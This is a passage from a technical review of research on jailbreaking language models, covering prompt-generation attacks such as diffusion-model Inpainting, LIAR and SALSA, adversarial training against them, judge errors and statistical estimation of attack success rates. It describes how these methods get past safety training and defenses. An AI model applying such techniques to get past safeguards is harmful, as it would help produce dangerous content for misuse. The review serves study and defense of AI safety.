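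VERA has a clear advantage for that purpose. On 50 HarmBench behaviors with Vicuna 7B as the target, it found 2.5 times as many successful prompts in 1,250 seconds as AutoDAN and more than five times as many as GPTFuzzer, which mutates handwritten templates. When each method was limited to 100 prompts per behavior, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN did slightly better than VERA, but some of their starting templates worked unchanged. VERA did best once the researchers removed those templates.

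VERA's prompts also had less wording in common than those of the other two methods, as measured by BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. BLEU doesn't measure whether the prompts use different strategies, so two role plays with no words in common would count as diverse. VERA is only partly independent of human templates, because the instructions to its generator list common jailbreak strategies.

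The prompts transferred well from hard targets to easy ones. Those found against Llama 2 7B succeeded 62.8% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 41.9% on Gemini Pro. These rates appear to cover only the prompts that had succeeded on Llama 2, since 10.8% of 400 behaviors is about 43 prompts and 27 out of 43 is 62.8%. Prompts found against Gemini Pro never succeeded on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, VERA succeeded on 9.6% of behaviors, while GCG and AutoDAN succeeded on none.

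### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) avoid training a generator for each request by using a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens in a text from the visible tokens before and after them. To generate text, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right.

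Such a model learns the joint distribution P(x, y) of prompts and replies. An attacker can therefore fix a reply r and let the model fill in the prompt that came before it, which approximates sampling from

P(x|r) = P(x, r) / P(r).

The attack is called Inpainting, after the technique of filling in missing parts of an image. It works as follows:

1. Place 64 hidden tokens in front of a compliant reply r. JailbreakBench supplies one for each of its requests.
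2. Let the diffusion model predict the hidden tokens, and keep the predictions with the highest confidence.
3. Restore r, and repeat step 2 until the prompt is complete, which takes 64 steps.
4. Send the prompt alone to the target model, and judge the reply it gives.

The method uses a fixed affirmative target as the reply r, but only to propose prompts. Any harmful answer counts as a success, even if it doesn't begin with r.

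The sampling is not exact. In the main experiments, the diffusion model always chose its most probable token. The attack also hid a random selection of r's tokens before each prediction to match training conditions, and this randomness apparently made the prompts differ between runs.

As with repeated replies to one prompt, if each of N independently sampled prompts works with probability a, the chance that at least one works is

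1 − (1 − a)ᴺ.

With a = 0.02 and N = 100, this gives about 0.87. The identity is exact, so the theoretical question is why we should expect a to be large enough to be useful.

Lüdke and colleagues answer by comparing the diffusion model and the target with a common reference distribution, such as the text that language models train on. Let ε₁ be the total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts for r and the reference's. This distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let ε₂ be an upper limit on the same distance between the target's replies and the reference's, for any prompt. A prompt counts as working if its expected harm is at least τ. Then

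a ≥ Q(expected harm ≥ τ + ε₂ | r) − ε₁,

where Q is the probability under the reference distribution. For example, let τ = 0.5, ε₂ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.03. If 10% of the reference's prompts for r have an expected harm of at least 0.6, then a is at least 0.07, and 50 samples succeed with probability 0.97 or more.

Safety training makes the bound much less useful. If the reference complies with some prompt 90% of the time and the target complies 1% of the time, ε₂ is at least 0.89. With τ = 0.5, the bound then requires an expected harm above 1, which is impossible. Lüdke and colleagues respond that the target itself can serve as the reference. This makes ε₂ zero, but only experiments can show how often the diffusion model finds prompts that work on that target.

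The experiments used LLaDA-MoE, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, to write 2,000 prompts for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. An attack counted as successful if StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored any reply above 0.5. The table includes three defended versions of Llama 3 8B. LAT perturbs the model's internal states during training, and MixAT combines attacks on tokens with attacks on input vectors.

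| Attack | No added defense | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored model | – | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |

The fairest comparisons are with Best-of-N jailbreaking and the paraphrases, since both also used 2,000 prompts per request, while PAIR drew only 20 replies. The paraphrases got past these defenses fairly often through natural rewording alone, so the defended models seem to have learned to refuse particular wordings. Conditioning on the reply accounts for the rest of Inpainting's advantage.

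Some of the successes may be errors. Inpainting generates prompts from the reply alone, without the original request, so they can drift from that request. One published prompt turned a request for a threatening message into a request for an alert about receiving one. A judge can easily mistake a harmless answer to such a prompt for a harmful one, and judging 2,000 replies makes a mistake more likely. Best-of-N's 2% on MixAT, also from 2,000 replies, suggests that the judge rarely mistakes plain refusals for harmful answers, but answers that drift from the request are harder to judge. With HarmBench's judge, Inpainting's success was 82% on LAT, 91% on circuit breakers and 45% on MixAT. Best-of-N still reached only 3% on LAT and 1% on MixAT, so the main finding holds, though Inpainting's 88% on MixAT is uncertain.

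The same prompts also worked on the August 2025 version of GPT-5, a commercial model that was not used to create them. With GPT-5's reasoning set to the minimum and 100 prompts per request, Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests, Best-of-N on 13%, and suffixes that GCG had optimized on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 4%.

Lüdke and colleagues say Inpainting takes orders of magnitude less computation than the other attacks to reach a given success rate, but they count only the computation needed to create prompts, not to generate the target's replies. This way of counting gives Best-of-N a total near zero, and it lowers Inpainting's total because the same set of prompts is used against every target. Generating the replies adds only a modest amount of computation for someone who runs the target locally. Beyer and colleagues estimate that 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B take about as much computation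 as 22 GCG steps. For a commercial model, 2,000 queries per request could be expensive and conspicuous.

The choice of diffusion model mattered most against the defended targets:

| Diffusion model | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

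Lüdke and colleagues see this as evidence that a model closer to the reference distribution makes a better attacker. But Dream also began training as a left-to-right model, which may explain most of the gap. The two LLaDA models differed only slightly in performance, although one had nearly nine times as much training data. Diffusion models fine-tuned to follow instructions performed poorly because they had largely lost the ability to infer a prompt from a reply. Lüdke and colleagues therefore suggest that developers release only the instruction-tuned versions.

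They also tried to adapt the prompts to a particular target. At each step, the diffusion model proposed eight versions of the prompt, and the attack kept the version for which the target gave r the highest probability. This worked no better than using the same computation to generate more unguided prompts.

### Sampling suffixes from small models

An attacker can also skip the conditioning and sample directly from the prior. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue a harmful request by up to 30 tokens. It sends the request with each of N continuations to the target and counts a success if any of them works. This leaves the request intact and adds fluent text, unlike Best-of-N jailbreaking, which scrambles the request. The published version, *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), has the same method and theorems.

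The theory begins with the best possible distribution of suffixes s for a request x,

ρ\*(s|x) ∝ ρ₀(s|x) exp(R(x, s)/β),

where ρ₀ is GPT-2's distribution, R is a reward for unsafe replies, and β controls how closely ρ\* must stay to ρ₀. If R is the log-probability of a chosen harmful reply and β = 1, the right-hand side is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. VERA trains a generator towards a distribution of this kind. LIAR instead draws N suffixes from ρ₀ and keeps the one with the highest reward.

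Beetham and colleagues bound the gap in reward between this procedure and the optimal generator by

KL(ρ\*, ρ₀) / (N − 1),

and conclude that sampling approaches the optimum as N grows. The inequality can't hold for the plain difference in expected reward. Suppose a single suffix works, with a reward of 1, and GPT-2 writes it once in a million tries. The KL divergence is then ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, so with N = 101 the bound is 0.14. But 101 tries almost never find the suffix, and the true gap is about 0.9999. The bound must therefore refer to a modified gap, and it does not guarantee that a hundred samples will be enough.

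LIAR's success depended heavily on the target model. With 100 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 97.1% of 104 AdvBench requests for Vicuna 7B but on only 3.9% for Llama 2 7B. Its average over six models was 79.5%, compared with 87.0% for AdvPrompter, a generator that needs 22 hours of training. GCG reached 86.4% with one suffix per request, which took 15 minutes to find, while LIAR was ready in 37 seconds and then needed less than a tenth of a second per suffix. Beetham and colleagues detected success by looking for certain keywords in roughly the first 30 tokens of the reply, so they probably counted many replies as successes that a stricter judge would reject. When they let Vicuna write 150 tokens instead of 32, LIAR's success rate fell from 96% to 88%.

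Their temperature tests show why a generator needs variety. At temperature 0.1, a single GPT-2 suffix succeeded on Vicuna 18.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 worked for 84.6% of requests. At temperature 0.6, a single suffix succeeded less often (15.6%), but at least one of 100 worked for 99.0% of requests. The suffixes generated at the lower temperature were too similar to one another.

Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, go further and leave the request out of the generator altogether. They collected 1,686 suffixes that GCG had optimized against three small models, then trained a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder turns a suffix s into a distribution over a vector z of numbers, and its decoder turns z back into a suffix. Training maximizes

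E[log p(s|z)] − β KL(q(z|s) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so the attacker can later draw a random z and decode it into a new suffix of up to 20 tokens. The attacker uses the same suffixes for every request.

Rajput and colleagues offer an intuition for why the new suffixes should work about as well as the old ones. If J(s) is the share of requests on which suffix s succeeds, the average of J under the generator differs from its average over the training suffixes by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.1 and the training suffixes succeed 60% of the time, generated ones succeed between 50% and 70% of the time. But the training distribution gives no probability to any suffix outside the 1,686, so the bound is tight only if the generator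 mostly copies those suffixes. If 90% of the generator's suffixes are new, the distance is at least 0.9, and the bound is almost meaningless.

Even so, the suffixes transferred to models that had not supplied any of the training suffixes. SALSA reached success rates of 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o, the latter more than twice the rate of the strongest baseline with the same number of samples. It generated a prompt in 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for the strongest earlier generator, which writes suffixes for a specific request. The success rates count a request as broken if any sampled suffix worked, so they do not measure how often a single suffix works. They suggest that much of a GCG suffix's effect is independent of the request, which is consistent with the universal suffixes that Zou and colleagues found.

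The four generators differ most in what they take from the target while creating prompts:

| Generator | What it samples | Feedback from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA | Prompts for one request | Judged replies during training | Some early prompts score higher than others |
| Inpainting | Prompts for a fixed reply | None | Prompts that fit the reply in ordinary text also work on the target |
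| LIAR | Continuations of a request | None | Ordinary continuations include some that work |
| SALSA | Suffixes for any request | None | Suffixes that broke other models resemble those that break the target |

For the last three, the target's replies only determine which finished prompts the attacker keeps. This makes the prompts reusable, but the generator can't learn from a target's refusals.

### Training models on sampled prompts

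Developers can use the same prompts for adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse attacks generated before or during training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that earlier adversarial training protects a model against small changes to a fixed set of harmful requests but covers too few of the ways those requests can be worded. A model trained this way can resist an optimized suffix but still answer a harmful request written in the past tense or in another language.

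Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), first samples prompts with Inpainting. For each of 100 HarmBench behaviors, LLaDA writes 1,000 prompts that fit a compliant reply r. The model that is to be defended answers all of them, StrongREJECT scores the answers, and the 16 most effective prompts go into the training set. DAT then trains on the resulting 1,600 prompts with continuous attacks, which add a perturbation δ to the prompt's input vectors. The perturbation is chosen to maximize

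log P(r|x + δ) − log P(refusal|x + δ),

and the model's weights then change to make this quantity smaller. If r has probability 0.01 and the refusal 0.50, the value is −3.9. A perturbation that changes these to 0.20 and 0.10 raises it to 0.7, and training pushes it back down. Another term penalizes the model for departing from its original output distribution on ordinary conversations.

Hu and colleagues tested the defended models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests with five attacks: GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, Inpainting and repeated sampling of the plain request. The table gives Inpainting's success rate and the share of requests on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. CAT is continuous adversarial training on the original requests.

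| Model and defense | Inpainting | Any of the five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 32% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 92% | 93% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 75% | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 14% | 18% | 46% |

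The last column comes from XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. DAT made both models refuse many more of these, though on Llama it was no worse than the other two defenses. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed on Llama but fell by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points on Qwen. Llama trained with weaker DAT settings answered almost as many harmless requests as the original Llama, but its resistance to Inpainting fell to about the level of earlier adversarial training.

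Almost all of DAT's gain over CAT and MixAT was against Inpainting, the attack that also supplied the training prompts. CAT and MixAT already held the other four attacks to success rates of 15% or less. On Llama, GCG succeeded slightly more often against DAT than against CAT (8% vs. 4%). The test requests came from a different collection, so DAT did more than memorize its training prompts. But the main tests did not include the past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method, so they don't show how far the protection extends to other natural rewordings.

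Both parts of DAT were necessary. A Llama model trained on the sampled prompts without perturbations held Inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests. The number and choice of prompts also mattered. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests after training on one highly effective prompt per behavior, and on 22% after training on the 16 most effective out of each 1,000. With the 16 least effective prompts instead, it succeeded on 61%, at the same rate of compliance with harmless requests.

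This selection departs from an assumption in the method's theory. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss has absolute value at most M and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε in total variation distance, the average training loss differs from the loss on natural harmful prompts by at most 2Mε. For example, with M = 5 and ε = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2. The proof assumes that training uses the prompts as the diffusion model samples them, but DAT keeps only the most effective 1.6%. The ablation suggests that the selection helps in practice, since the least effective samples taught the model little.

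The selection also requires more computation, because the developer has to generate, answer and judge 100,000 prompts before training begins. An attacker can respond by changing the generator. Lüdke and colleagues cite later work that trains the diffusion model to generate prompts with more harmful results, which raised its success rate further.

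## Measuring and comparing attack success

An attack success rate depends on the test procedure as well as on the attack and the target model. When a judge gives graded scores, the tester has to choose the lowest score that counts as a success, which *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) calls τ. For example, a reply with a StrongREJECT score of 0.625 is a success if τ is 0.5 and a failure if τ is 0.75. The reply also depends on its permitted length, the decoding method, the number of samples and details of the software.

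### Requests and settings

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines sources of error at each stage of safety testing. One source is the small number of requests, sometimes as few as 40 in published tests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 50 successes on 100 requests, it runs from about 40% to 60%. These intervals don't account for the extra randomness from sampling replies, or for differences between test requests and what people ask in practice.

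Comparing two attacks request by request can give a clearer answer than comparing their overall rates. Suppose one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 requests and another succeeds on the same 50 plus ten more. The confidence intervals for their overall rates overlap, but if the attacks were equally good, all ten differences would favor the same attack only about once in 500 tests. Few papers publish results for each request, so readers usually can't make this comparison. Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small test sets. Fifty requests are enough to show a large effect, and larger sets would make slow attacks such as GCG take even longer to test.

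Measured attack success also depends on how the requests are worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests and estimated how often each version would draw a harmful reply. The probability often differed by several orders of magnitude between versions of the same request. For one request to Phi-4, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most effective paraphrase. Testing only one wording per request can therefore greatly underestimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to that request when it is worded differently.

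Software settings are easier to overlook. Before each reply, Llama 2 generates a whitespace token that isn't visible in the finished text. If the attacker leaves this token out of the target, GCG has to make the model skip it, which is difficult. In Beyer and colleagues' test on 100 HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded on 91% when the target included the token and on 63% when it did not. They also varied the settings for Llama 3.1 8B one at a time:

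| Setup | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference setup | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face library instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Looser token filter from a standard GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed in the suffix | 73% |
| Model weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large to explain that way. The token filter also matters because GCG searches over tokens, while a user can only send text. When the model's software converts that text back into tokens, neighboring tokens can merge, so the model may receive a different suffix from the one GCG tested. A strict filter removes suffixes that no typed text could produce.

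Evaluations have no common standard for reply length. HarmBench generates 512 tokens, while LIAR's main test used roughly the first 30. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish its reply, as it would for a user. They also recommend sampling several replies at realistic settings, because chatbots rarely use greedy decoding.

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts count. A single-trial test judges only the reply to the final prompt, while a many-trial test counts an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds. The GCG results above are many-trial rates, with each of the 250 search steps counted as an attempt. They are not comparable with the usual GCG results, which are single-trial.

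### Judge errors

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored 5,269,564 replies with both HarmBench's Llama 2 13B judge and StrongREJECT's Gemma 2B judge. HarmBench's judge gave higher success rates, as expected from its looser definition of success. The gap between the judges reached 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models but was much smaller for others, so the choice of judge could change how attacks and models rank. The gap differed clearly even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

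*ECHO* describes one reason Gemma 3 12B looks less safe under HarmBench's judge than under StrongREJECT. The model often complies with a harmful request without giving much detail. HarmBench's judge counts such replies as successes, while StrongREJECT gives them low scores.

When two judges disagree, only human labels can show which is wrong. In a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues, an automated judge scored OpenAI's o1 as resisting about 87.5% of StrongREJECT jailbreaks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 79%. Beyer and colleagues read these figures off a chart and calculated a p-value of about 0.004, so the difference was unlikely to be chance. Human reviewers put the rates at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated both models' resistance, especially Claude's.

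*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on replies produced by attacks. It covered 100 HarmBench requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks: GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and repeated sampling of the plain request. People labeled 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5. By the paper's counts, they rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful, even though they accepted partial compliance and did not require the information to be correct. The paper prints the harmful share as 78%, but it also reports that the labels became less common as harm increased, which fits the counts.

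The study then gave 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, to four other judges, including HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. They might do better on an unfiltered set of replies, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, leaving mostly difficult cases. But an attack's measured success depends on how judges classify the difficult cases, and a low error rate on a mixed set of replies is weak evidence that they classify those correctly.

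The study corrects for false positives by multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. For example, a measured rate of 80% and a precision of 0.5 give a corrected rate of 40%. The study also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. If half the flags are correct and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of three flagged replies is harmful is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The probability is lower if the judge repeats the same mistake on similar replies.

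Precision alone does not correct for harmful replies that the judge misses. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimated both kinds of error from 300 conversations labeled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. Its best judge flagged about 12% of harmless conversations and missed about 15% of harmful ones. If the true success rate is p, the judge therefore reports

0.85p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.12 + 0.73p.

*ATTCK-R* gives an expected error of about 2.5 percentage points, but by this formula the error is that small only for true rates between about 35% and 54%. An attack that never succeeds would appear to succeed 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 78% of the time. The formula can be reversed to recover p if the error rates are the same for every attack and model, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they vary.

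False positives matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 5,000, an attack that collects 10,000 harmless replies to a request will get at least one flag about 86% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this implicit judge hacking and finds that Best-of-N benefited from it more than other attacks did.

The paper uses the term "explicit judge hacking" for attacks such as REINFORCE-GCG, which optimize a judge's score and can exploit its errors. Using a second judge for the final test helps only if the two judges make different errors. *ATTCK-R* used the same judge to guide its attack and to measure the results.

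The risk grows when the attacker also trains a model on the scores. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an attack that repeatedly improves a generator this way and samples new prompts from it, so any bias from the judge can grow with each cycle. It found that the judge AEGIS counted empty replies as successes, and that Llama Guard 3 and 4 gave high harm scores to the gibberish that circuit breakers produce. A generator trained on those scores could learn to trigger gibberish. The paper chose StrongREJECT instead, citing its close agreement with people and near-zero average bias. This is compatible with the 22% precision above, because average bias over many kinds of reply does not measure how often the judge is right about the replies it flags. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recommends examining what an automated attack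 produces as well as its score.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can repeat the same mistakes. *LatentBreak* (2025) concluded that HarmBench's judge was reliable because its success rates barely changed across three random seeds, but this shows only that the judge was consistent. A GPT-4 judge varied more and gave more false positives.

### Predicting success with many samples

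Testing 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. The average success rate of a single attempt is not enough to make this prediction. If every request has a success probability of 0.10, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds on about 99.5% of requests. If half the requests have a probability of 0.001 and half have 0.199, the average is still 0.10, but at least one of 50 attempts succeeds on only about 52% of requests, including nearly all of the easier half and fewer than 5% of the harder half.

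Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the probability varies between requests. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities θ follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

The parameters α and β determine its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). A small α means that many requests have probabilities close to zero.

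For a request with probability θ, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the Beta density gives another Beta density with β + N in place of β, so its average over all requests has an exact form:

E[(1 − θ)ᴺ] = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α). The success rate with N attempts is therefore approximately

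ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average probability of about 0.09. The formula predicts success on 73% of requests with 100 attempts and 89% with 1,000. If every request had a probability of 0.09, 100 attempts would already succeed on more than 99.9%. The exponent α controls how quickly the remaining requests are broken. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the unbroken requests unbroken. With α = 1, they leave 10%. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their formula implies the opposite.)

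To use SABER, a tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version starts from the measured success rate with n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that treats each request's observed share of successes as its true probability. The simpler method predicts too few successes because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero probability of ever succeeding. A request with θ = 0.005 has no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, but at least one in 1,000 attempts about 99% of the time.

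The tests used 159 HarmBench requests, three attacks, and two judges, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini as targets. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) Some predictions were easy because the true rate was close to 100%. The largest error was on GPT-4.1 mini with the random text changes that Hughes and colleagues used. The true rate was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the simpler method predicted 67.0%. With 40 requests instead of 159, SABER's average error was still only 2.9 points.

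The attacks' ranking depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt on GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes succeeded less often than ADV-LLM, a trained suffix generator. By 15 attempts they succeeded more often, and with 1,000 their success rate under HarmBench's judge was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

SABER's main assumption, that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, becomes riskier over longer extrapolations. A Beta distribution gives no request a probability of exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a fifth of the requests could never be broken, the true limit would be 80%. The main tests extrapolated only tenfold. A twentyfold extrapolation, from 50 attempts to 1,000, had an average error of 2.3 percentage points. The same judges scored both the small and large samples, so SABER predicts how many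 requests a judge will count as broken, including false positives. The formula also assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply directly to attacks such as PAIR that learn from earlier replies.

### Importance sampling for rare replies

SABER needs at least some successes. For a single prompt whose harmful replies are very rare, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. As described earlier, they reweight replies from an altered model, q, that is more likely to produce harmful ones:

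P(harmful|x) = Σ P(y|x) h(y) = Σ q(y|x) [P(y|x)/q(y|x)] h(y),

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The second sum is an average over replies from q, and the ratio in brackets is a reply's weight.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 0.001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 500 are harmful and each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001. This estimate is typically off by about 3%. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 37% of the time.

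The altered model must produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Suppose the original gives harmful reply A with probability 0.0001 and harmful reply B with probability 0.0009, while the altered model gives A with probability 0.5 and B with only 0.00001. About 99% of the time, 1,000 samples from the altered model contain no B, and the estimate is close to 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining 1%, a single B has a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 0.09. Nearly every estimate is therefore too low, even though the average over many repetitions is correct.

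Angell and colleagues build the altered model by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates text. Two adjustments keep the altered model close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each token, so the altered model can still produce anything the original can. The other switches back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After that, both models give the same probabilities, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

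The ideal altered model would produce only harmful replies, in the same relative proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal P(harmful|x), so one sample would give that probability exactly. No one can build that model without already knowing which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues instead try many combinations of steering strength, mixing and switching point on a tenth of the requests, and choose the one whose distribution appears closest to the ideal.

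The method was tested on five open models with the StrongREJECT requests. Its estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across all the paper's tests it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check with any practical number of ordinary samples. Even an estimate of one in 1,000 from 10,000 ordinary samples has a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

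The method needs the model's weights for steering, and the judge's errors affect its estimates. If the judge flags one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, the method can't measure a true probability of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use the estimates to guide a search, since the estimates can distinguish two prompts that both draw only refusals in ordinary tests.

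### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be after release, when users send far more prompts than any test includes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows a certain behavior, then convert it to a score

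ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in big samples. For a wide class of distributions, it implies that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is approximately a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds then satisfies log(1/n) = aψ + b, which gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The published formula has the wrong sign for b. Since a is negative, the score rises with log n, so −log p falls as a power of n. If the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in n, the worst of 10,000 prompts would have p ≈ 10^(−2.67), or 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

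Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that assumes normally distributed scores. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within one order of magnitude 86% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the method that assumes a normal distribution.

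These tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful reply, because the model can compute it in a single pass. Like GCG's target, this measure misses replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts remained useful and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 0.5.

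Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed reply with their own estimates of the probability of any harmful reply. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 99.9% of prompts are at or below τ, for example, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new prompts is above it is 0.63. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests and predicted the risk on the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the held-out prompts were rewordings of requests already represented in the 30%.

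Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who runs GCG or trains a prompt generator changes that distribution, so a forecast from ordinary prompts is not an upper limit on what such an attack can achieve. However, Jones and colleagues note that a search can find prompts so unusual that no user would send them.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

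Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. The unit of the budget can change the result. In Chao and colleagues' count, PAIR needed about ten queries per success and GCG 256,000. But each GCG evaluation takes one pass through the model, while each PAIR query generates a reply, which takes one pass per token. By Beyer and colleagues' count, a full PAIR run of 60 attempts uses up to 60,000 passes, so GCG uses about four times as many. For someone attacking a commercial model, queries are the better unit because they cost money and a provider may notice them.

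Computation should include everything the attack uses: the attacker model, the judge, any training and the sampling of target texts. The attacks also need the same access to the target. An attack that uses the target's gradients has an advantage over one that uses only its replies, and a suffix transferred from another model has a disadvantage against one optimized on the target. Every attack should get the same number of sampled replies, at the same temperature and length. Otherwise, one attack can score higher only because it had more attempts.

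Fluency matters when the target has an input filter. In Li and Liu's tests, a perplexity filter nearly eliminated GCG's success and barely affected their own suffixes, so the size of their lead over GCG depends on whether the test includes a filter. A fair test would either require all prompts to pass the same filter or report results with and without one.

The same judge should score every attack, and no attack should have used that judge during its search. Beyer and colleagues recommend at least two common judges and a manual check of about 100 replies for each new attack. They also point out that some defenses were trained against the usual affirmative opening. A fixed-target attack may fail against such a defense even though other attacks still work. For example, R2D2 resists GCG but not PAIR.

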